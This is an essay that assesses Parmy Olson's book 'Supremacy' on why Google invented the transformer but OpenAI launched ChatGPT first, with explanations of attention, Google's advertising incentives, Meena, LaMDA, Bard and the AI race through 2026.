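# Parmy Olson's "Supremacy" on why Google invented the transformer and OpenAI launched first

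## The book and the 2017 transformer paper

*Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT, and the Race that Will Change the World* is a 2024 book by Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion. It follows Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Both set out to build artificial intelligence as capable as the human mind. In Olson's account, both believed at first that companies such as Google and Microsoft should not fully control the technology, and they spent years looking for a way to organise their laboratories that would prevent it. But only such companies could supply the money and computing power they needed. OpenAI tied itself to Microsoft, DeepMind stayed inside Google, and the founders' ideals gave way to the two companies' commercial aims. Olson compares the pair with Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse,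 whose contest over electricity supply ended, as she tells it, with General Electric as the real winner.

Olson does not present either man as a schemer. In *The Race for AI Supremacy*, a conversation with Hendrix (2024), she attributed the outcome to the "gravitational pull" of the big companies and called the book a story about control. The book won the 2024 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award, according to the publisher's text on Schweitzer Online's *Supremacy* page.

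In 2017, researchers at Google designed the transformer, the kind of neural network that today's chatbots run on and the source of the "T" in ChatGPT. Olson covers the invention and its reception inside Google in Chapter 9, "The Goliath Paradox". Chapter 10 moves to OpenAI, which built its GPT models on the design. In that chapter's opening pages, excerpted in Outlook Business as *Book Extract*, Olson writes that Google's management wanted to keep the technology "in a metaphorical cupboard". Chapter 13 covers the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

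Before she began the book, Olson was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, where, according to BookTrib (2024), she was the first to write about a secret effort at Google's top AI laboratory to break away from the company. She explains in her note on sources that quotations introduced in the present tense ("says", "recalls") come from her own interviews. By that rule, six of the transformer's eight inventors spoke to her for chapter 9. Many other interviewees appear only as former employees or people familiar with the matter, because they feared the consequences of speaking. She also lists seven published sources for chapter 9: the inventors' paper, a Google blog post, a video of a Google product demonstration and four press reports. She proposed the book to her agent about a month after ChatGPT came out, so she probably gathered most of her interviewees' recollections when the paper's importance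 was already widely known.

### From recurrent networks to attention

Google Brain was Google's deep-learning research group until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. It employed some of the best-known people in the field, including Geoffrey Hinton, but former employees told Olson that vague goals from management held it back. In those years, Google relied on recurrent neural networks to process language, running them over billions of words a day.

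A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the text so far. Each update depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, so no step can begin until the one before it has ended. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, noted that earlier improvements had not removed this constraint. The constraint wastes hardware because researchers train neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which have thousands of cores, compared with perhaps four in a laptop's processor, and are fast only when they can do many calculations at once.

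Recurrent networks also have difficulty relating words that are far apart. Uszkoreit (2017) used the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" in *Transformer*, the blog post in which Google presented the design that August. A recurrent network must process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant, and the more such steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn.

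Attention is an operation by which a model weighs how much each word in a text matters to each other word. It was not new in 2017. Researchers had been adding it to recurrent networks for several years; Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. For every word their network computes three lists of numbers, using weights that it has learned in training. The query encodes what the word needs from the others, the key encodes what it has to match such a need, and the value is the information it passes on. Stacked with one row per word, these lists form the matrices Q, K and V, and the operation is

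Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Kᵀ is K with its rows turned into columns. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of words, and the score is higher when the query of one better matches the key of the other. dₖ is the number of entries in each query and key, 64 in the paper's standard model. Longer queries and keys tend to give larger scores. If their entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each score has variance dₖ. Dividing by √dₖ brings the scores back to a moderate size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step the softmax would leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V then gives each word a new representation, a weighted average of the values of all the words.

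A simplified example, with invented scores for only two words, shows the arithmetic. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", suppose the scores for "it", after division by √dₖ, are 2 for "animal" and 1 for "street". Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27, so the new representation of "it" comes mostly from "animal". If "wide" replaces "tired" and the two scores swap, "street" has the weight of 0.73 instead. The last word can change the scores for "it" because the network repeats the operation in several layers, and by the later ones the representation of "it" already includes some information from "tired" or "wide".

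All of this is matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for every word at once, and any two words are a single step apart regardless of their distance in the sentence. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. This hardly matters for the sentences that translation systems handle, since attention needs less computation per layer than recurrence as long as the sentence has fewer words than each representation has numbers (512 in the standard model). It matters more for long documents, and Vaswani and colleagues already planned to look at restricted forms of attention for them.

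The 2017 transformer ran eight attention operations, called heads, side by side in each layer so that different heads could pick up different relations between words. With only one head, translation quality fell noticeably. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the designers added to each word a pattern of numbers that encodes its position. The network had an encoder, which processed the sentence to be translated, and a decoder, which produced the translation. The decoder still wrote one word at a time, as chatbots built on transformers usually do, so the design saved time mainly in training and in processing the input.

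### The lunch and the eight authors

Olson begins the story in a Google cafeteria two floors below co-founder Larry Page's office. Illia Polosukhin, a 25-year-old Ukrainian who was about to leave Google, was having lunch with Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit. Uszkoreit had been at the company for more than ten years, and when he told people at parties that he worked on Google Translate, they laughed. He thought the incentives at Google Brain had produced something like a self-important university department, where the many new arrivals from academia cared more about being first author on a paper or presenting at a conference than about making good products. This was his view of a neighbouring group, since the 2017 paper lists him under Google Research, not Google Brain.

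The affiliations listed on the paper make it hard to call the transformer a Google Brain invention without qualification. Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser listed Google Brain, while Uszkoreit, Niki Parmar and Llion Jones listed Google Research. Aidan Gomez appears under the University of Toronto, and Polosukhin, who had left Google by then, appears under a private email address. Google's later timeline, *Our 10 biggest AI moments so far*, credits Google Research.

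At the lunch, somebody asked whether a translation system could drop its recurrent networks and use attention alone. Olson does not say who. "Attention Is All You Need" credits Uszkoreit with the proposal in its note on who did what. The lunch may well have started the project, but the idea was older. The paper cites a rare earlier case of attention without recurrence, in a 2016 paper Uszkoreit co-wrote.

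The dates are also imprecise. In a July 2023 column in The Japan Times (2023), Olson wrote that five months of experiments followed the lunch, while in the book the team decides to publish after about six months. The paper appeared in June 2017, so the lunch would have taken place around the end of 2016 or the start of 2017.

Colleagues who passed Uszkoreit's whiteboard looked at his diagrams with polite scepticism, and with some reason, since Vaswani's early versions did no better than Google's existing systems. Then Shazeer joined. He was a company legend who had helped build the system that decides which advertisements appear on which web pages. In Olson's version, he joins as word of the project spreads. In Madhumita Murgia's account for the Financial Times, *Transformers*, he overhears Uszkoreit and Vaswani in a hallway and offers his help on the spot. Both accounts can be true, though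 they put the decisive moment in different places.

Olson writes, somewhat vaguely, that Shazeer found a way for the model to handle large amounts of data. The contribution note in "Attention Is All You Need" credits him with proposing the scaled form of attention in the formula above, the multiple heads and the method of encoding position. It also says that Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models, Parmar tuned and tested countless variants, Jones wrote the initial code, and Kaiser and Gomez replaced it with a faster library. Olson's account gives Parmar and Gomez no role. She also calls Vaswani the lead author, although the paper says "Equal contribution. Listing order is random."

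Uszkoreit, who grew up in Germany, recalled that the German output soon read better than Google Translate's, and Polosukhin noticed the same in French. Both recollections are supported by the published BLEU scores, which rate from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's translation matches human ones.

| System | English to German | English to French | Calculations to train (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system, single model | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
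| Best earlier result, several models combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, standard size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Even the standard transformer beat every earlier system at translating into German, with about a seventh of the computation that Google's earlier system had needed. The French results are less clear. The standard model fell short of the older systems, and Vaswani and colleagues give the large model's score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. The lower figure would put it behind the best combination of earlier models. On a single machine with eight GPUs, the standard model took 12 hours to train and the large one took three and a half days.

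The pronoun struck Jones because working out whether "it" means the animal or the street seems to require some knowledge of animals and streets. He told Olson that AI had never managed this classic test of intelligence. When the researchers changed "tired" to "wide", one of the attention heads shifted its weight from the animal to the street, and Jones wondered whether he was seeing the first signs of real intelligence. Uszkoreit's post reports the same observation more soberly. In French, "animal" is masculine and "street" is feminine, so each needs a different pronoun. The transformer chose correctly both times, but the Google Translate of the day did not. The evidence is one pair of sentences and one head out of eight, in a single layer of a translation model. Neither Uszkoreit nor the paper gives a success rate over a larger set of such sentences, so the example shows that the network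 could do this, but not how reliably.

Jones suggested the title on the last night, when the team was working late and Vaswani was napping on an office sofa between bouts of writing. It was the first thing that came into Jones's head, a play on the Beatles' "All You Need Is Love". By his account, Vaswani said nothing, got up and walked off. Jones later saw the title at the top of the paper.

### What the authors claimed in 2017

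The paper's claims are narrow. Vaswani and colleagues presented a translation model that performed better than earlier ones and took less computation to train. They showed that it could also analyse the grammar of English sentences. With little adaptation, it beat all but one earlier system at that task. They planned to try it on images, audio and video. Uszkoreit went a little further and judged the design "particularly well suited for language understanding". Neither document mentions chatbots, web search or a model that would write on any subject.

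Olson compares the transformer to the arrival of the smartphone, and Vaswani told her that such systems are engines for thinking, but both were speaking in hindsight. She wrote in her 2023 column that the researchers had not realised the magnitude of their discovery, but in the book she reports Kaiser's account that Shazeer already believed the invention would change everything. Kaiser was there, but he was recalling it years later, and the paper makes no claim that bold. Its closest thing to a forecast is a passing remark that "bigger models are better", based on experiments whose largest network had 213 million adjustable numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, three years later, had 175 billion.

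Google also released the code with the paper, and Uszkoreit told readers in his post that they could train their own transformer with a few commands.

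## Olson's explanation: size, monopoly and the advertising business

Google gave its competitors the means to build on the transformer by publishing the design and the code. It was also well placed to build on the transformer first, with more data, computers and researchers than almost any other company. In chapter 9, "The Goliath Paradox", Olson tries to explain why it was slow to do so. The paradox, she argues, is that the size and dominance that helped Google to invent such things also stopped it from using them. She splits the argument between this chapter and chapter 13, "Hello, ChatGPT", and it is strongest when the pieces are put in order.

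### From dominance to delay

Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned most of its revenue from advertising, much of it from ads that people clicked on after a search. A chatbot's single answer gives people fewer chances to click on ads than a page of links does. Olson gives the example of asking whether condensed or evaporated milk is better for pumpkin pie. Google returned a long list of ads, recipes and articles, while ChatGPT gave one detailed answer. If Google launched a popular chatbot, people would search less, and the chatbot would cannibalize the company's search revenue. A start-up with no search engine didn't face that risk.

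Google's size also slowed decisions. According to Olson, researchers and engineers often had to clear even small details with several levels of managers. New products also had to promise a lot of money. Polosukhin told her that Google acts seriously only when billions are at stake, and that a billion-dollar business is hard to build. An experimental chatbot with no revenue would have failed that test even if it conversed well.

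None of this would have mattered much if Google had had a close competitor, but it handled about 90% of the world's searches and, in Olson's view, felt no need to innovate. In chapter 13 she cites the search results page as evidence. Between 2000 and 2005 Google put ads on a blue background and limited them to one or two links at the top. Later the background changed to green, then yellow, and then disappeared, while the ads took up more of the page. Users put up with this because they thought they had no alternative.

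A company in this position also attracts attention. Olson describes executives who constantly worried about public criticism or action by regulators. On this reasoning, an offensive remark that might pass almost unnoticed from a start-up's chatbot would make headlines if it came from Google's.

Olson treats Google's caution as sincere. She writes that many researchers agree that management really did try to keep AI from harming society. She mentions the company's AI guidelines, which she thinks were largely copied from DeepMind's, its ethics reviews, which sometimes involved outside experts, and a 2018 announcement by its top lawyer, Kent Walker, that it would hold back facial recognition because of possible misuse. She contrasts these with Duplex, a system that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented in May 2018. In the demonstration, Duplex phoned a restaurant to book a table,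 using "ums" to sound natural, and the person who answered never learned that the caller was a machine.

Olson concludes that managers and press officers described Google's approach as prudence, when the company most wanted to protect its reputation and its place in the market. Duplex only partly supports this judgement about motives. The episode shows that Google's care was uneven, but it also counts a little against the idea that the company was too frightened to show new AI in public.

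### The revenue at risk

Chapter 13 gives Alphabet's revenue for 2021 as $258 billion, with more than 80% of it from advertising. Both figures match Alphabet's annual report for that year, which lists $257.6 billion in total revenue and $209.5 billion, or 81%, from advertising. But in the next paragraph, Olson writes that the ads business alone made nearly $260 billion a year. She has evidently used the total again, which overstates advertising revenue by about $50 billion. The slip doesn't damage her argument, but the relevant figure is the $148.95 billion from search and some smaller related services, since the advertising total also includes YouTube and the ads that Google places on other companies' websites.

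Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10% of searches in 2021 had moved to a Google chatbot that earned half as much per question. If R is search revenue, s the share of searches that move and r the chatbot's earnings as a fraction of what search would have earned, the lost revenue is

R × s × (1 − r) = $148.95 billion × 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ $7.4 billion

That is 5% of search revenue and just under 3% of Alphabet's total. The calculation treats every search as equally valuable, which probably understates the loss. Olson points out that questions about health and products are among the most lucrative to sell ads against, and people might well take those questions to a chatbot. If the searches that moved earned twice the average, the loss would be $14.9 billion. Google would also have to pay to run the chatbot.

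Alphabet, which made a net profit of $76.0 billion that year, could have absorbed either loss. But if a rival launched a chatbot first, Google would lose all the revenue from the searches that moved to it, $14.9 billion in the basic case, instead of half. If launching its own chatbot would have kept those users, holding back made financial sense only as long as the chance of a rival launching was below one half (in general, below 1 − r). Olson's argument therefore depends on Google's monopoly as much as on its ads, because fear of cannibalization can explain the delay only while executives believed that no one else was likely to launch.

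Google's payments for default placement show how much it would spend to protect its position in search. Citing the US Justice Department's antitrust case, Olson writes that in a single year Google paid Apple, Samsung and other companies more than a third of its net profit to preinstall its search engine on their devices. The figure disclosed at the trial was $26.3 billion for 2021, or 35% of that year's profit, so her proportion is correct. That sum is about three and a half times the loss in the illustration. However, the payments are not evidence of any decision about a chatbot.

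### The witnesses

In chapter 9, Olson describes a conversation at a coffee machine in which Shazeer, who was then working on the transformer research, told Pichai that the invention would replace Google search. Pichai seemed to brush this off and told him to look into it. Olson has the story from Kaiser, who overheard the conversation, and she doesn't give Pichai's version. Even if Kaiser remembered the exchange exactly, the transformer was then a promising translation model, and few chief executives would have reorganised a company around it. Olson adds that Shazeer also promoted the transformer in an internal memo to Google's leadership. The memo would be much better evidence than an overheard remark, but she doesn't quote from it.

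The evidence about Meena, the chatbot that Google built next, is firmer. Olson writes that Shazeer and a colleague wanted to show it to outside researchers, prepare a public demonstration and use it to improve Google's rather clumsy voice-operated Assistant. She cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives kept Shazeer from releasing Meena to the public or building it into Google's products. Olson writes that the executives feared for Google's reputation or, more exactly, for its advertising business. She names no source for the claim about advertising, although much of her explanation depends on it.

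Sridhar Ramaswamy, who ran Google's ads and commerce business from 2013 to 2018, told Olson that Google search exists to make people click on links, and "ideally ads". He said the ad team was typically four to five times the size of the team responsible for unpaid results, and that it was very hard to start a product that was "the antithesis of the core model". Few people knew these incentives better, but Ramaswamy left more than a year before Google announced Meena, and he then co-founded Neeva, an ad-free search engine that competed with Google. He can explain why managers might have resisted a chatbot, but he can't confirm that this is why they did. Neither can Polosukhin, who had left even earlier.

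### Meena and LaMDA

Olson writes that Meena could make puns, banter and debate philosophy. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) printed conversations of this sort in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. In one, a user asks whether horses go to Harvard, and Meena replies that they go to "Hayvard". The researchers acknowledged that they had cherry-picked these conversations, so their systematic tests are a better guide to Meena's abilities.

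Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Its designers trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To measure its quality, they asked paid online workers whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The score is the average of the two percentages. The specificity test keeps dull programs from scoring too well. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" got 70% for making sense but 0% for being specific, so it scored 35%.

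In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested. This was a large lead over those chatbots in January 2020, but only in small talk. Adiwardana and colleagues noted that their fixed set of test conversations contained no basic arithmetic or questions such as how fast a cheetah is. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well Meena would have answered the questions people type into a search engine.

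For the same reason, it is hard to accept Olson's remark in chapter 13 that ChatGPT "wasn't all that different" from Meena. GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, had 67 times as many parameters as Meena, which could take in only 128 word fragments of the preceding conversation. Olson also writes that Google kept Meena "under wraps", which is true of the model but not of the research. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced Meena on Google's blog in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* and suggested uses such as practising a foreign language. The team also published many of Meena's conversations. Outsiders could not talk to Meena, however. WeRSM's *Google Built A Chatbot That Can Chat About Almost Anything* noted that Google was not releasing an external demonstration for the time being.

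Olson may also overstate Shazeer's part in Meena's beginnings. She writes that he and a colleague started work on it soon after the transformer paper, but he is not one of the Meena paper's eleven authors, who thank him for comments and help. He did co-write the paper on Meena's successor, LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications).

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. Its training took slightly more computation than GPT-3's (3.55 × 10²³ calculations against 3.14 × 10²³), so Google had the means to build a model on OpenAI's scale.

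Simply making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. The researchers therefore had workers rate thousands of replies and trained LaMDA to predict the ratings. At each turn, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, discarded those whose predicted safety rating was too low, and ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were predicted to be, giving sensibleness three times the weight of each of the other two.

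Google also trained LaMDA to check facts. The model first drafted a reply, then sent queries to a search tool and used the results to revise the draft. In one published example, the draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is implausible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. After two queries, LaMDA removed the claim and added that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to a source.

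The finished model's replies made sense 92.3% of the time. Of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world, 73.2% made claims that could be traced to a known source, a measure the researchers called groundedness. The model gave a link in 65% of the cases that called for one. So roughly one factual reply in four contained something a checker could not confirm. An unconfirmed claim isn't necessarily false, and a source can be wrong, but this was a poor result for a company whose main product is finding information. When the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest as a teaching exercise, about 30% of its replies included facts they could not trace to a known source.

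Thoppilan and colleagues concluded that LaMDA was still far behind people in safety and groundedness, and they presented it as a recipe from which Google might eventually make products. Olson calls it perhaps the most advanced chatbot in the world and writes that its text was almost indistinguishable from a person's. The test results support her on fluency but not on factual accuracy, so Google may have had a reason to hold LaMDA back that was unrelated to advertising.

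She also writes that only a few employees could use LaMDA. That changed in August 2022, when Google began letting small groups of people in the United States try it through an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app offered three narrow exercises: imagining a place, breaking a goal into smaller tasks, and talking about dogs. Users could not ask about whatever they liked, so the test was much more limited than a public launch. But it began three months before ChatGPT came out.

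### Slow adoption and the authors' departures

Olson writes that the transformer's inventors were disappointed by how little Google did with it. By her account, the company took several years to use the design in Google Translate or in BERT, a language model that helps the search engine interpret what people type. Even a small German start-up applied it to translation before Google did.

Google's own dates support Olson on Translate but not on BERT. Google published BERT in October 2018, sixteen months after the transformer paper, and announced a year later that its search engine was using it. In June 2020, three years after the paper, Google described a Translate system that was part transformer and part recurrent network. Google put the transformer into search, its most valuable product, where it improved the existing page of results, but held back the chatbots that might have replaced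 that page. This fits Olson's point about cannibalization better than her more general complaint that everything at Google moved slowly.

By the time Olson was writing, all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google, and most of them had founded AI companies. She presents their departures as a harmful consequence of Google's hesitation, with Shazeer as her main example. Frustrated, he left in 2021 and started the chatbot company Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, another LaMDA developer. Olson compares Google to a giant squid that sucks in every innovation in its path. Former employees had founded about 2,000 companies, according to Pichai, and Google often invested in or bought such companies.

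Shazeer's later career fits the comparison well. He returned to Google in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal that also gave the company rights to Character.AI's technology (Quartz, 2026). The book came out the following month, so its statement about the eight authors was already out of date. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's current family of models, but left again in June 2026 for OpenAI. He researches methods of building models there, according to Chang's *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Vaswani, in the same month, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

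More departures followed. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that Jeff Dean was leaving after 27 years at Google to form a start-up with three other senior AI colleagues. By then Google had been offering chatbots to the public for more than three years, so a refusal to release them can't explain this later wave. Axios lists money, computing power, a company's prospects and trust in its leaders among the things top researchers weigh, and most of these would have mattered in earlier years too. Olson has good grounds for connecting Shazeer's first exit with Google's caution, but the connection can't hold for all eight, because Polosukhin left before the transformer paper was published.

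## ChatGPT's launch, Google's response and the race since

Alec Radford, a young researcher at OpenAI, had spent at least six months on language experiments that led nowhere, including a model trained on two billion Reddit comments. As Olson tells it in *Battle to Win the AI Race*, the published extract from chapter 10, he at first saw the transformer as a "crushing blow" from Google, which had far more expertise. Later, when Google seemed to have no big plans for it, Radford and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's best-known scientist, decided to use it themselves. Google was using the transformer to interpret text, and Sutskever wondered what would happen if OpenAI used it to generate text.

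### Dropping the encoder

In Google's translation model, the decoder produced each new word from the encoder's output and the words it had already written. Radford and Sutskever kept only the decoder. In such a model the user's text and the reply form a single sequence, and the network has one task, which is to predict the next word. For a text of n words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the sum

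Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), for i = 2 to n

Each P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The network must not use that word to predict it, so the decoder sets the attention scores for all later words to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those scores into weights of exactly 0. With this mask, a GPU can process every position at once. "The animal was too tired" yields four predictions in a single pass, from "animal" after the first word to "tired" after the first four.

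This made the model simpler to enlarge. A translation system learns from pairs of matching sentences, but any text can train a next-word predictor, because each word is the correct answer for the words before it. The designers also had only one stack of layers to enlarge, instead of two connected stacks. In his *Stanford CS25* lecture, Chung, who was then working on ChatGPT at OpenAI, examined what justifies those extra structures as models grow. Olson's explanation, in the chapter 10 passages collected in *Origin story of the GPT*, is that a decoder-only model was quicker and easier to troubleshoot and grow.

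Olson credits Radford and Sutskever with realizing that they could drop the encoder, but Google researchers had published the idea first. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, published in January 2018 by Liu, Saleh and colleagues including Kaiser and Shazeer, used a decoder-only transformer to write encyclopedia articles. OpenAI's GPT-1 paper cited it for the design that June. OpenAI's advance was in how it trained the model and how much it was willing to enlarge it.

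OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, then refined it on smaller collections such as questions and answers from Quora (Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), quoting a Wired profile). GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had about 1,500 times as many. Most observers had expected the benefits of size to tail off by then, and Gwern admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he was surprised when they did not.

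OpenAI's staff did not think they had a safe lead. A former manager told Olson about waking up nervous that Google would release something much better, because it had the transformer and its own chips for training AI.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI rehearsed ChatGPT's launch with DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It offered DALL-E 2 to a waiting list of about a million people in April 2022 and to everyone five months later. Altman had for years advised start-ups to release products early and learn from what users did with them.

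*Hello, ChatGPT* attributes OpenAI's next release to a rumour that Anthropic, a rival laboratory, was working on a chatbot. In early November 2022, OpenAI's managers told staff that the company would launch its own within weeks. About a dozen people worked on it, according to a person close to OpenAI, and they built it on GPT-3.5, an upgrade of GPT-3. Leaders told staff it was a "low-key research preview", not a product launch. Some employees were still uncomfortable because they didn't know how the public might misuse such a fluent model. Much of this had already appeared in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a November 2023 report for the Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. Olson lists it among her sources, so the two accounts are not independent.

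The chatbot often got facts wrong. Olson writes that the researchers chose not to make it more cautious, because a more cautious version declined questions it could have answered correctly, and that they "calibrated it to sound more authoritative". OpenAI disclosed the first claim in its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT*, which lists plausible but incorrect answers among the model's limitations. The post has nothing about tuning the model to sound authoritative. That claim, the more damaging of the two, is either Olson's own reporting or her reading of the trade-off.

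Altman argued that hundreds of employees had already tested the chatbot and that people needed to get used to AI before the more powerful GPT-4 arrived. OpenAI's general policy, which it called "iterative deployment", was to release systems in stages and study their effects in actual use. The argument is reasonable for a small experiment, which is what OpenAI expected. When staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, but more than a million did. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, learned of the 30 November launch only after it happened, and Olson writes that safety staff then struggled to monitor the traffic for abuse. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have studied the effects closely under those conditions.

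Olson writes that ChatGPT had 30 million registered users after two months. The figure usually quoted for the same date is 100 million, which the bank UBS estimated from website traffic as the number of people who used ChatGPT in January 2023. The difference between registered and monthly active users can't explain the gap. ChatGPT required an account at the time, so everyone who used it in January should also have been a registered user. Traffic figures can run high because they may count a person with a phone and a laptop twice, or include visitors who never logged in. Olson doesn't say where her number comes from, but it is probably closer to the number of people who had used ChatGPT. Both figures are far higher than anything OpenAI's staff had bet on.

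### Code red, Bard and the merger

Less than three hours after Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter, one user called it "immediately a better starting point for me than Google". Within weeks, Google's executives declared a code red, an internal alarm over the danger to the search business. Olson cites Nico Grant and Cade Metz's New York Times report on the alarm, dated 21 December 2022, three weeks after the launch.

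Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, had stopped running Alphabet in 2019 but returned for a series of emergency meetings, which Grant reported on 20 January 2023. The New York Times obtained a recording of another meeting, at which a manager pointed out that smaller companies such as OpenAI seemed to worry less about releasing radical AI tools. Executives told the teams behind products with at least a billion users, such as YouTube and Gmail, that they had only months to add some form of generative AI. Olson asks how OpenAI, with fewer than 200 AI researchers, had overtaken Google, which had nearly 5,000.

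Google's executives were frightened by the prospect of people taking their questions elsewhere. ChatGPT's revenue can't have been the immediate reason for their alarm. Olson puts the 2023 revenue from its $20-a-month subscription at an estimated $200 million, about 0.13% of what Google earned from search in 2021. A Google manager who had proposed ChatGPT and forecast its revenue correctly would have been turned away under the billion-dollar standard that Polosukhin described.

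Pichai asked employees throughout the company to test a new chatbot and rewrite its bad answers. On 6 February 2023 he announced it as Bard, powered by LaMDA. Only selected testers could use it until 21 March, when Google opened a waiting list in the United States and Britain, just under 16 weeks after ChatGPT came out. Olson gets the order of events slightly wrong. She writes that YouTube added tools for generating film settings and swapping outfits before Google turned to LaMDA, but YouTube announced those tools on 1 March, after Bard was announced, and was still only planning to release them in the coming months.

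Bard's launch material wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, after journalists noticed the error. Olson mentions the error but not the fall in the share price, which would have supported her argument that Google had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's announcement the day before that OpenAI's technology would power its search engine, Bing.

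Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, in the earnings figures of the clothing retailer Gap. A few days later the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation in which Bing declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappily married. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was still pleased with the launch, and said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". But Bing took few searches from Google. Olson gives Bing's share of searches in early 2023 as 6%, and *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) puts it at 4.5% three and a half years later. The two figures may be measured differently, but neither suggests that a chatbot was enough to draw people from Google to another search engine.

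On 20 April 2023, Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind, which had competed for researchers and computing power for years, into Google DeepMind. Many had expected Jeff Dean to lead the new unit, but Pichai chose Hassabis. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis had told his staff that DeepMind must not become the "Bell Labs of AI", inventing things for others to sell. In his email about the merger, he wrote of AI's potential to transform science and society, but Olson thinks the real purpose was to help "a panicked Google beat a business rival". The timing supports her view, since the merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

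Olson is less fair when she writes that Hassabis had missed the revolution in language models. In December 2021 DeepMind described Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Like the rest of Google, DeepMind had the technology but had not released a chatbot to the public. The merged unit's main task was Gemini, the family of models that later replaced LaMDA in Google's chatbot.

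### Did Google lose its lead?

"From the outset, none of this made sense," Olson writes of Google's scramble, because the company "had done everything early". Google was early with the transformer, and arguably with chatbots, since it announced Meena in January 2020. The claim is weaker for large text-generating models, because although Olson points out that Google had LaMDA years before GPT-4, GPT-3 came before LaMDA. By November 2022 Google still had the advantage in money, chips and distribution, while OpenAI had two years' experience of letting outsiders use its models. Google missed the chance to be first with a popular chatbot.

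Google took about three years to catch up. In November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro model rose to the top of closely watched rankings, and Alphabet's market value had grown by nearly $1 trillion since mid-October, according to Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*. Google claimed 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app, against 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, so the real gap was more than 150 million. Bergen and Purnell also report that Google escaped a break-up in the US antitrust case partly because of the perceived threat from AI newcomers, so OpenAI's early lead may have helped protect the monopoly that Olson blames for Google launching second.

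In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's combined score from many tests. Dias notes that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by four points at less than half the running cost. The lead lasted a few weeks. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but missed the date because internal tests showed it lagging behind rivals in areas such as coding, according to two people quoted in *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. Brin had urged hundreds of employees in April to move faster. In July Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but denied that it was losing the race (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*).

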